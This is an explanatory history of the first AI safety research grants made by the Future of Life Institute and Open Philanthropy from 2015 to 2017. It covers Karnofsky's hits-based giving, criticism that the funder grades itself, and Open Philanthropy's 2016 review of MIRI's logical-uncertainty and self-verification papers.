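# How funders and researchers later judged the first AI safety grants

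## The first grants for AI safety research, 2015–2017

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that reliably do what people want, and how to prevent serious accidents as those systems grow more capable. Until 2015, only a few organisations worked on it, and they had little contact with mainstream computer science. Between 2015 and 2017, two funders made the first sizeable grants for it. One was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, which gave away money from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The other was Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The funders and recipients have since published quite different accounts of what the grants achieved.

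At the time, Daniel Dewey, the FLI officer in charge of the grants, compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and a safety engineer makes sure it does not blow up. Dewey told Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, that most of the money in AI paid for the first kind of work.

### Musk's gift and the call for proposals

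In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists three main results: an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, which more than 8,600 people signed; a document setting out research questions; and a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk. According to the announcement reproduced in Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk gave the letter as his reason for the gift, agreeing with leading researchers that safety mattered. According to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that helped to organise the conference, most of the money was for technical research on AI and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

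The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then issued a public request for proposals, inviting researchers to compete for about $6 million in a first round of grants. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small team for up to three years. Centre grants, of up to about $1.5 million, would set up a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

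Applicants had until 1 March, about six weeks after the news of Musk's gift, to send a short summary, a draft budget and a CV. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was FLI's president, counted about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, more than sixteen times the sum on offer. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals by 17 May. A panel of scientists ranked these proposals, which ran to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre.

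On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winners: 32 research projects, one centre, and four conferences or educational programmes. The centre, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, received $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total. According to the amounts in FLI's list, the research projects averaged about $149,000, and ten received less than $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call for proposals.

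This was partly because FLI had told finalists by email that a $250,000 proposal was much more likely to be funded than a $500,000 one, and that $100,000 would be better still. Open Philanthropy, which was following the process closely, thought this pressure on budgets had made applying less worthwhile. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which sets out Open Philanthropy's reasoning, suggests that some strong teams may have withdrawn as a result, and that this may be part of why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That gap looks more serious now, because deep learning went on to produce the leading AI systems.

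The project summaries in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), cover a wide range of subjects. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to design systems that notice when they are in a situation nobody foresaw and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on inferring what people want from what they do, allowing for procrastination and bad planning. Peter Asaro at the New School studied who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI planned to hold back the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas turned out most promising.

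### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy made risks from AI one of its priorities in March 2015, while FLI was sorting its first applications. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Howie Lempel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and in late June its representatives sat in on the meeting where the panel chose the winners. Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund all the proposals that the panel thought strongest.

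Open Philanthropy's money was more useful than its size suggests because of a condition on Musk's gift. FLI had to spend the $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, so any project that lasted only one or two years would leave a gap in the later budget that FLI could not easily fill. Open Philanthropy's money removed this problem for the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

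Many of the people involved knew one another. According to the GiveWell page, Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, and one applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) submitted two applications. Its former director worked at GiveWell, and its director at the time shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dewey, who had helped to run the FLI grants, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and Open Philanthropy relied partly on his opinions when it assessed those grants in 2017.

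MIRI received the other early grant that people still argue about. A nonprofit founded in 2000, it turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, agent foundations, was a mathematical study of how an ideally reliable reasoning system would work. FLI had already awarded $250,000 to a MIRI project on aligning very advanced AI with human interests, and $49,310 to AI Impacts, a forecasting project based at MIRI. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the coming year. It was the largest grant MIRI had received, and equalled about a quarter of its annual budget. Open Philanthropy gave the money despite serious doubts about the research.

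In the same years, Open Philanthropy also funded university groups and the AI company OpenAI. It gave Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, and it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

### What the funders said they wanted

FLI told applicants that it would judge proposals by how "topical" and "impactful" they were. A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. Priority went to research that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then. Teams could qualify for this priority by studying advanced future AI directly, or by working on a present-day problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards solving a long-term one. The second route opened the competition to ordinary computer scientists, which was much of its purpose. It also relied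 heavily on reviewers' judgment, since a researcher can describe almost any work on reliability as a first step.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used "impact" to mean expected good per dollar. It asked reviewers to weigh eight criteria, including scientific rigour, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, the likelihood of opening new lines of research, and the grant's possible role in someone's career. FLI welcomed risky projects if the possible payoff was large enough.

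FLI also wanted to fund work that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for the usual funders. It said a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic science, or for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This conflicted slightly with the wish to attract established academics, who are best able to raise money elsewhere.

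Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found other funding, but said that this did not greatly worry it. It cared about the additional projects, but also wanted the field's first formal request for proposals to go well. It hoped to see many different approaches, because nobody could yet tell which ones would matter. It wanted the academics who applied to feel that their time had been well spent, and it did not want talented people to become discouraged and lose interest in the subject.

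Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, stated the same priority more bluntly in 2016. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that much of the near-term goal was to get more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, and that a growing field could be useful even if the particular work Open Philanthropy funded was not. He added that this would go best if the people it supported were doing good and plausibly useful work.

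Open Philanthropy warned on the GiveWell page that the full benefits of the grants lay in the long-term development of the field, so it did not expect to know with any confidence how far the projects were succeeding. It planned to track publications and conference talks, and FLI would collect a progress report from each team every year. But if papers were never the main purpose, the number published after two years is weak evidence of either success or failure.

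Open Philanthropy set more definite terms for MIRI. It expected to review its support in more depth after two years, and to continue it only if it saw a more convincing argument that the mathematical research mattered, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Four questions to ask of a grant

Anybody who judges these grants afterwards can ask four different questions:

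1. Did the project produce good work?
2. Was the work relevant to the risk?
3. Would it have happened anyway?
4. Did the grant help a field to grow?

Specialists can usually judge the quality of the research within a few years by reading the papers. Relevance is harder to judge because it depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like. A method designed for one type of system may lose most of its relevance when researchers move to another type, even though the paper's quality hasn't changed. Judges in 2017 and 2026 can therefore reach different verdicts without either having misread the work.

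The third question is how much difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it, known as its counterfactual impact. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and the answer also depends on whose money is in question. Musk's gift paid for most of the FLI programme, which would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 mainly added some marginal projects, meaning projects funded only because there was extra money in the pool. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) puts their number at about eight of the 37. That figure is uncertain because, without the extra money, the panel might have kept some of the eight and cut other teams' budgets to pay for them. Some of the eight might also have found money outside the programme. If the best of the 37 projects would have won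 a grant from Musk's money alone, its success counts in favour of the FLI programme but is very weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

The fourth question concerns field-building, which is spending meant to draw researchers, legitimacy and institutions to a subject, regardless of what individual projects find. Standard tools include workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. In 2017 Open Philanthropy published a set of case studies of young fields, including bioethics and American geriatrics, and concluded that these obvious methods often work. It is hard to tell from the growth of AI safety alone what the FLI grants did, because AI as a whole was growing very fast at the time and others were also spending money on safety.

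An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a professor wins $150,000 to make image-recognition software warn its users when a picture is unlike anything it has learned from. The team publishes three good papers, so the grant passes the first test. The method works only on small systems of a kind that researchers soon abandon, and nobody finds a way to extend it, so the grant does badly on relevance. A government agency had also been about to pay for the same research, so the papers would have appeared anyway. However, the professor uses a little of the money to hold a workshop on AI safety, which the agency would not have paid for. A doctoral student who had never heard of the subject attends, changes plans, and ten years later leads a research group in the field. A funder that wanted additional research could fairly call this grant a waste, while one that wanted more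 people in the field could be very pleased with it.

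## Hits-based giving, the case for accepting that most grants fail

In April 2016, nine months after FLI named its winners, Open Philanthropy published Holden Karnofsky's essay *Hits-based Giving*. Karnofsky argued that a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should often back projects that will probably fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for the rest. He was prepared to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure. Open Philanthropy applied this approach to all its giving, including its grant to MIRI later that year. This makes the early AI safety grants harder to judge, because a list of failed projects does not show that a funder chose badly if it expected most of its grants to fail.

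### Why a funder might prefer long shots

Karnofsky started from expected value, which a funder calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he regarded them as equally promising.

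This premise removes the usual reason for avoiding risk but gives no reason to seek it, so Karnofsky needed separate reasons to think that the best opportunities are often risky. His main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops for poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose results they could not predict, and changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and left aside whether each effect was good.

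In the podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said he had begun with a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, and he called the case studies "cherry-picked". Open Philanthropy later paid historians to check some of them. But a collection of successes can't show how often similar bets failed, or whether the successes made up for the failures. The cases do make it plausible that one grant can have an effect large enough to make up for many failed ones.

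Karnofsky also thought foundations were unusually well placed to take risks. Governments have far more money but must justify their spending to the public, and companies need a profit. A foundation can support an idea that is unproven, hard to explain or decades away from being useful.

His other argument was an analogy with venture capital, where investors lose money on many companies and make most of their profit from a few. Karnofsky thought that the differences between charity and business made the approach even more suitable for charity. He may be right about which risks to take, but investors can learn from their risks much more easily, because they eventually sell their shares and the price shows whether they chose well. Safety research has no market price. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's current chief executive, accepts that risky grants offer less chance to learn and adjust,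 but argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their possible benefits can more than make up for this.

The example with the two grants also assumes that a failed grant does no harm, but a failed attempt to build a research field can leave the subject worse off than before. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that this seemed to have happened to nanotechnology and perhaps cryonics, where promoters attracted publicity without winning over scientists and made the topics almost impossible to work on in universities. He wanted to avoid the same mistake in AI safety.

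### What Open Philanthropy would not require

Karnofsky then went through a number of ordinary rules for sensible spending and rejected those that would have ruled out something like the Green Revolution. Open Philanthropy would not insist on:

- **Strong evidence.** Gathering it takes time and money, so an idea that already has strong evidence usually has other funders too.
- **A high chance of success.** A funder can rarely justify a confident forecast of a large effect without the evidence just mentioned.
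- **Expert agreement.** Karnofsky would worry if no expert at all shared his view, but where experts disagreed he was willing to take sides.
- **Avoiding controversy.** Many of the largest successes involved changing social norms, which somebody usually wants to keep.
- **A full justification in writing.** He feared that staff would avoid good grants because they were hard to explain to the public.
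- **Strict avoidance of conflicts of interest.** Open Philanthropy would disclose personal connections and try to correct for them, but would not exclude friends as advisers or recipients.

Karnofsky wrote most personally about conflicts of interest. He had become friends with people who shared his interest in effective giving, and lived in the same house as some of them. If he asked all his friends to stop advising him or seeking grants, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most. He admitted that such friendships greatly increase the danger of poor judgment. But if a handful of projects account for most of the good a funder does, rejecting one of them because it came from a friend could do more harm than several biased decisions.

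This reasoning works only if the funder's friends have unusually good ideas, and friendship would make a funder more likely to think they do. This was a practical problem in AI safety because of the personal ties behind the first grants.

### The proposed safeguards

Karnofsky had given up so many rules that he needed another way to tell a good long shot from a bad one. He relied mainly on well-informed people. He thought staff should study a field deeply or build close relationships with somebody who had. They should ask whether a problem was important, whether others were neglecting it and whether anyone could make progress on it. They should also imagine how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided. Finally, they should know the other funders well, because a project that suited another funder might not need the money, or that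 funder might have refused it for good reasons.

When a grant involved friends, he wanted staff to seek out the best counterarguments, understand the main issues themselves, and consult colleagues without such connections.

Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because he thought compromise among many people tends to produce reasonable, easily defended choices and seldom extraordinary ones. His ideal grant would go to a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciated, on the recommendation of a trusted specialist, with few or no conditions.

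By 2018 Open Philanthropy had turned this preference into a formula, which Karnofsky described to Wiblin and Harris. Half of a programme officer's grant money had to go to grants that Karnofsky and Cari Tuna found convincing. Another 40% could go to grants that they found merely reasonable. For the last 10%, the officer sent a short email, and the grant went ahead if nobody saw a serious problem within 24 hours.

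The FLI programme worked differently, with a public call, a panel of scientists and dozens of small awards. Some critics wanted Open Philanthropy to work that way more often. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an important topic is not enough to justify a grant. It says the applicant should also show relevant expertise and a workable method, and a panel of specialists should assess the method, preferably after an open competition. The disagreement is about whether a panel would recognise a future hit. Karnofsky expected most people to be sceptical of the best ideas at first. If he was right, a panel would tend to reject those ideas, but it would also reject many bad ones that a single enthusiastic officer might approve.

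Karnofsky knew that his approach could look arrogant, but he thought observers could tell the difference by how a funder behaves. An arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions, and may decide that the cause justifies lying or coercion. A funder following his approach should admit its doubts, work hard to understand the arguments against its views, and keep to ordinary standards of honesty even when an idea seems enormously important. These are reasonable tests of a funder's character, but a funder could pass them and still choose poor grants for many years.

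### What a run of failures can show

A run of failures may be only weak evidence that a funder misjudged its grants. Suppose that a programme makes 37 grants, as many as FLI did, and that each independently has a 10% chance of being a hit. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The chance that all the grants miss is 0.9 to the power of 37, or about 2%, so a funder with no hits should seriously doubt the 10% estimate. If each grant has only a 2% chance, however, the chance of no hits is 0.98 to the power of 37, or about 47%, so a funder that had estimated every probability correctly would still get no hits almost half the time.

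The same calculation for other numbers of grants gives these chances of having no hits at all:

| Number of grants | 10% chance each | 2% chance each | 0.5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 96% |
| 37 | 2% | 47% | 83% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | 5% | 47% |

Suppose that a hit does 100 times as much good as spending the same money on something safe, and that a miss does no good. A funder whose grants each have a 2% chance of being a hit then does twice as much good on average as the safe option, while a funder whose grants have a 0.5% chance does half as much. Yet after 37 misses in a row it is hard to tell which funder made the grants, because that result is less than twice as likely for the worse funder as for the better one. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up about 64% confident that it was the worse one.

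A smaller set of grants provides even less evidence. Open Philanthropy's share of the FLI money funded about eight additional projects, and at any of these rates it would be unsurprising if all eight failed. The failure of a single grant, such as the one to MIRI, would barely change the odds.

The calculation also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, which real safety grants don't quite do. Many of the 2015 projects depended on the same guess, that researchers could do useful work on the safety of advanced AI before anybody knew how to build it. Making more grants offers little protection if they all depend on a guess that turns out to be wrong. Suppose this guess had an even chance of being right, and each project had a 20% chance of a hit if it was right and no chance otherwise. Each project would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance of no hits from 37 projects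 would be about 50%, compared with 2% if they were independent.

Hits-based giving can be judged fairly only if the funder defines a hit before the results come in. A project on machine learning might lead to a method that AI companies adopt, a student who later runs an important laboratory, an influential change in the law, a new research centre, or a famous paper. If each of 37 projects has an independent 2% chance of each of these five outcomes, the chance of at least one hit across all the projects is about 98%. A funder that chooses its definition afterwards will therefore nearly always have a success to report. A real test would require the funder to name the outcome in advance, set a date, and decide who will judge whether it has happened.

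### The charge that the funder grades itself

A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail can blame every failure on bad luck and treat any success as proof of its skill. Karnofsky also expected outsiders to see many good grants as speculative, poorly supported and the product of a closed circle. Such criticism is therefore consistent with hits-based giving, but it isn't evidence that a grant is good, because many bad grants look speculative and poorly supported too.

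Benjamin Hoffman made the best-known version of this complaint in his 2017 essay *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. Effective altruism is a movement, closely connected with Open Philanthropy, that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Hoffman compared it to a three-year-old who has learned that stickers on her behaviour chart please her parents, so she covers the whole chart with stickers herself.

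Hoffman argues from Open Philanthropy's history. GiveWell earned trust by studying charities carefully, but it measured its own success by visits to its website and the money donors gave on its advice. Those figures show how much people trusted GiveWell, not how many people it helped. GiveWell then used that trust to move into more speculative giving, which outsiders were less able to check. Open Philanthropy grew out of that work and went further in 2017 with its grant to OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman found no point at which anyone had checked whether the earlier promises had come true.

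One of Hoffman's examples was VillageReach, a charity that helped with vaccination logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for about $1,000, and donors gave it more than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt its analysis, but in 2017 it was still counting those donations towards its own impact. Hoffman also pointed out that in 2013 GiveWell had stopped commissioning outside reviews of its work.

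Hoffman thought GiveWell unusually careful for a large funder, and did not think the OpenAI grant unreasonable on its own. The examples come mostly from global health, where researchers can at least count deaths and cases of disease. This makes the complaint more worrying for AI safety, where nobody can count the disasters that research has prevented.

Hoffman proposed waiting for results before trusting the same people with more money and power, and accepted that this would slow down good programmes. This is difficult to apply to long shots. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that philanthropy generally takes five to twenty years to show an effect. A funder that made its first AI safety grant in 2015 and waited for proof would have made no more until at least 2020. Hoffman also made a less drastic suggestion, to ask for trust separately for each new venture. A funder could then keep making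 risky grants, as long as it did not present the size of its last grant as evidence for the next one.

### Whether published reasons can settle it

Defenders of hits-based giving usually answer the charge that no result could count against the theory by saying that critics can check a funder's reasons even when they can't yet judge its results. Karnofsky promised that Open Philanthropy would publish the main arguments for and against a decision, the assumptions behind it, the process, and what a reader could do to reach a confident opinion. An outsider can then check years later whether the assumptions were correct. The funder may have been unlucky if they were correct and the project still failed, but if they were plainly wrong, it made a mistake that the high failure rate of long shots doesn't excuse.

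This is a good reply, but Karnofsky himself weakened it by warning that the published explanations would often be incomplete and unconvincing. Other staff wrote them after the decision-makers had approved the basic case. Some of the real reasons, such as private opinions about who in a field was good at their work, would never appear.

Numerical forecasts are harder to dispute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organisation began recording them in early 2016, after it had made the FLI grant, so that it could check their accuracy later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

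Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy did only slightly better than that, at 0.217. Its staff were quite well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, but they were much worse at telling in advance which events would happen. The main exception to their good calibration was events they were at least 90% sure of, which happened only a little more than half the time, though Prieto had just eight such forecasts.

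More importantly for a theory about rare successes, few of the forecasts were long-term. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Forecasters usually scored their own predictions. Some of Prieto's examples are about approval, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, or a 75% chance that an expert it trusted would think the work very good. Such forecasts are useful for managing grants, but they don't resolve Hoffman's objection, because they predict whether the funder and its advisers will still be pleased.

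In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old attempts to predict events at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague for anyone to say whether they were right. A promise that a grant will help AI go well is also too vague to check.

### What the funder has said since

In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky counted about $11 million of AI grants in 2016 and said that Open Philanthropy could not yet point to any tangible impact from its work on AI. In 2018 he named farm animal welfare as the clearest early success, because food companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. For AI he was content with an intermediate sign, that more people were doing safety research than before, especially with Open Philanthropy's money. That test is fairly easy to pass, since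 paying people to do safety research almost always increases the number who do it. He told the philosopher Will MacAskill in the *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* that he wanted more of a track record before presenting the approach to other donors as a good way to give.

Karnofsky left in April 2024, and in November 2025 the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, published *Hits-Based Giving*, a new version of his essay. It keeps the example of the 500 and 5,000 deaths, the Green Revolution and the pill, but replaces the conservative lawyers with the polio vaccine. It is also more careful about risk. The funder now suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. It expects many grants to turn out roughly as planned. It also refuses to fund a project if it isn't sure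 what success would look like. That condition might have been hard for the FLI grant to meet, because Open Philanthropy expected to learn little about whether the projects were succeeding.

The new version lists hits and disappointments, and AI safety is in neither group. The three hits are the campaign to build more housing in American cities, the campaigns for farm animals, and David Baker's work on designing proteins, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The disappointments include work on malaria that has not yet saved lives and proposals for pandemic preparedness that legislators mostly did not fund.

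Berger has been more willing to call the early spending a success. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review he described the return on early spending in AI safety and housing as surprisingly large. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists among the organisation's biggest wins that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015 onwards. Berger admits in the letter that he had struggled for years to describe the track record clearly, and that staff compiled the list for the change of name. Because they chose the successes after seeing the results, the list is weaker evidence than a forecast from 2015 would have been.

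Berger's main example from AI safety is a training programme now called ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, or MATS. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first course had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety. Berger mentions in a footnote that his wife works at MATS. The grant fits Karnofsky's theory, since a small amount of money given to an unpromising group had a large effect. However, it came four years after Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI and three years after its grant to MIRI.

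## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016–2017

Before its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy organised a detailed review of MIRI's research. Its advisers and a group of outside computer scientists read some of MIRI's recent work, and most were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway and published its reasons and many of the reviews. MIRI published a reply that included forecasts it had made before the reviews came in. Outsiders can therefore check this assessment more closely than most judgments of the early safety grants.

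### What MIRI was trying to work out

MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could make a very capable AI system safe without understanding, at least in principle, how it ought to reason. The best existing theory was AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, and the theory leaves out some problems that any real machine would face, because AIXI is separate from the world it reasons about and has unlimited time to think.

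MIRI called its work on these gaps highly reliable agent design. Its researchers asked:

- how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself;
- how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it or are running the same program;
- how it should estimate the answer to a calculation that it has no time to finish;
- how it could trust a more capable successor without working out everything the successor will do.

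Four of the five results in the review were about logical uncertainty, the problem of estimating the answer to an unfinished calculation. One outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016), explained it with the digits of π. Ordinary probability theory deals with missing information, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, but no information is missing, because the definition of π determines it. By the usual rules, the probability that the digit is 7 must therefore be exactly 0 or 1. A sensible person would instead say about 1 in 10, and would make sure that the probabilities of the ten digits added up to 1. MIRI wanted a general theory of how to make such guesses.

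Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained why this might matter for safety in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He used formal logic because it was the best tool mathematicians had for making exact statements about what a program will do, but he did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of it. When an AI system chooses an action, it is in effect searching for the input that maximizes a very complicated function, which measures how good the world would be after each possible action. The system can't calculate this function exactly, so it has to guess. Soares worried that nobody knew how to make such guesses properly, even in theory.

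Logical uncertainty also comes up in decision theory. Suppose two copies of the same program play a game in which each can cooperate with or betray the other. Each copy should take into account that the other will make the same choice. But the program will in fact choose only one option, which makes the other option logically impossible, so a copy must reason about an impossibility to compare the two.

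### How the review worked

MIRI put forward five results from the previous year and a half. Three were finished papers and one was an unpublished draft. The fifth was a new result called logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and asked Open Philanthropy to keep secret.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, although it lists only seven outside reviews. It asked them whether the work was sound and new, how long another specialist would have needed to do it, and whether it helped anyone understand reasoning with limited time. It left the question of whether the work would make AI safer to four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk,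 reviewed the secret result.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole programme and talked to MIRI's staff many times. The advisers then met for a day with Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour papers by newer staff for the review, because it wanted to know how useful further hires would be. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. Choosing papers this way was reasonable for deciding whether to fund MIRI's growth, but it made the review a poor measure of everything MIRI had achieved. The review also left out a paper on game theory that Soares thought more likely to impress outsiders than any of the written papers the reviewers read. He later explained that it had not met Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

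Open Philanthropy had difficulty finding judges who were both qualified and independent. For the most specialised paper, it could find only one suitable outside reviewer. Christiano knew MIRI's work better than almost anyone outside it, but he had collaborated with its researchers and had since come to prefer an approach based on machine learning. He was also the adviser who thought best of MIRI, which Open Philanthropy suggested might be because he had thought about the subject longest. His old ties might also have made him generous, or his newer interests too critical. One reader later complained that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it, so they might share a blind spot.

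MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account before it came out. The published version is so critical that MIRI can't have had much control over the conclusions, though readers can't tell whether MIRI influenced the wording.

### What the reviewers found

The reviewers thought much better of one paper than of the rest. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar studied programs that update themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must be able to check its own successor in the same way. The obvious method fails because a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't use its own logic to show that a successor with the same logic will prove only true things.

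Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this obstacle by giving each version of the program slightly weaker assumptions than the one before. A program with assumptions strong enough for ten updates can approve a successor with assumptions strong enough for nine, and so on. They built a working version of this in HOL, an existing system for computer-checked proofs.

The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system of this kind that could support as many levels as its users wanted, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a real self-updating program and lacked one part they would need to do so. Soares accepted the point. Kumar was leading the follow-up work with one of the FLI grants, but progress was slow because HOL itself needed improvement.

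The two advisers who read this paper, MIRI's best-received, were less sure that it would help with AI safety. One expected future systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and prove theorems only occasionally, and thought there were easier ways around Gödel's obstacle. The other rated the paper about as promising as the proposals researchers had sent to FLI.

A paper on inductive coherence, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, addressed logical uncertainty more directly. They described a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as it runs. If a statement has a proof, its probability approaches 1. The probabilities also follow certain logical relations between statements before the program has proved or disproved them. For example, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1.

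Both outside reviewers doubted that this was very useful. One pointed out that the running time was doubly exponential, so the number of steps could grow like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has more than 300 digits when n is 10. MIRI was not looking for a practical program. Soares replied that earlier ideal theories could not run on any computer, so even an impractically slow program was progress.

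A more damaging objection was that the results described only what the program would do eventually, so somebody who stopped it after a day could not tell how good its estimates were. One adviser considered this a safety problem, because the program could assign complete certainty to a false statement for a very long time, as long as it eventually corrected the mistake. The adviser would have felt safer with a less powerful system that accurately estimated its own uncertainty.

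The third published set of reviews was the harshest. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor had studied how to predict the results of many calculations when some take much longer than others. If the delays grow fast enough, a forecaster has almost nothing to learn from. For example, when the result of calculation n arrives e^n steps late, a forecaster has seen only 13 results by the millionth step. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that no method can then always keep up with the best available forecaster. They next assumed that one of the forecasters was already making the best possible predictions, and proved that their program would eventually do equally well.

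One outside reviewer found gaps in the central proof but suspected that MIRI could repair it with considerable effort. The other reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". An adviser added that the assumption of an ideal forecaster had removed most of the difficulty.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress on this programme. After talking to its advisers, it judged all the work they had reviewed comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought the same student would get much further with a supervisor.

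Some of MIRI's supporters found this comparison unfair because a student usually works on problems that others have already defined, whereas MIRI was trying to state new problems precisely. A good definition can be valuable even if the theorems that follow from it are easy. Steinhardt answered that the reviewers had considered this. One had asked at length why anyone should care about the particular properties in the inductive coherence paper, and had found no good answer in it. This supports Open Philanthropy, since the reviewer objected to the choice of definitions as well as the ease of the proofs.

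Open Philanthropy also thought that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might support. It was less confident about this, because some advisers thought the approach could be valuable if done well. But the advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That outcome looks far more likely now than it did in 2016.

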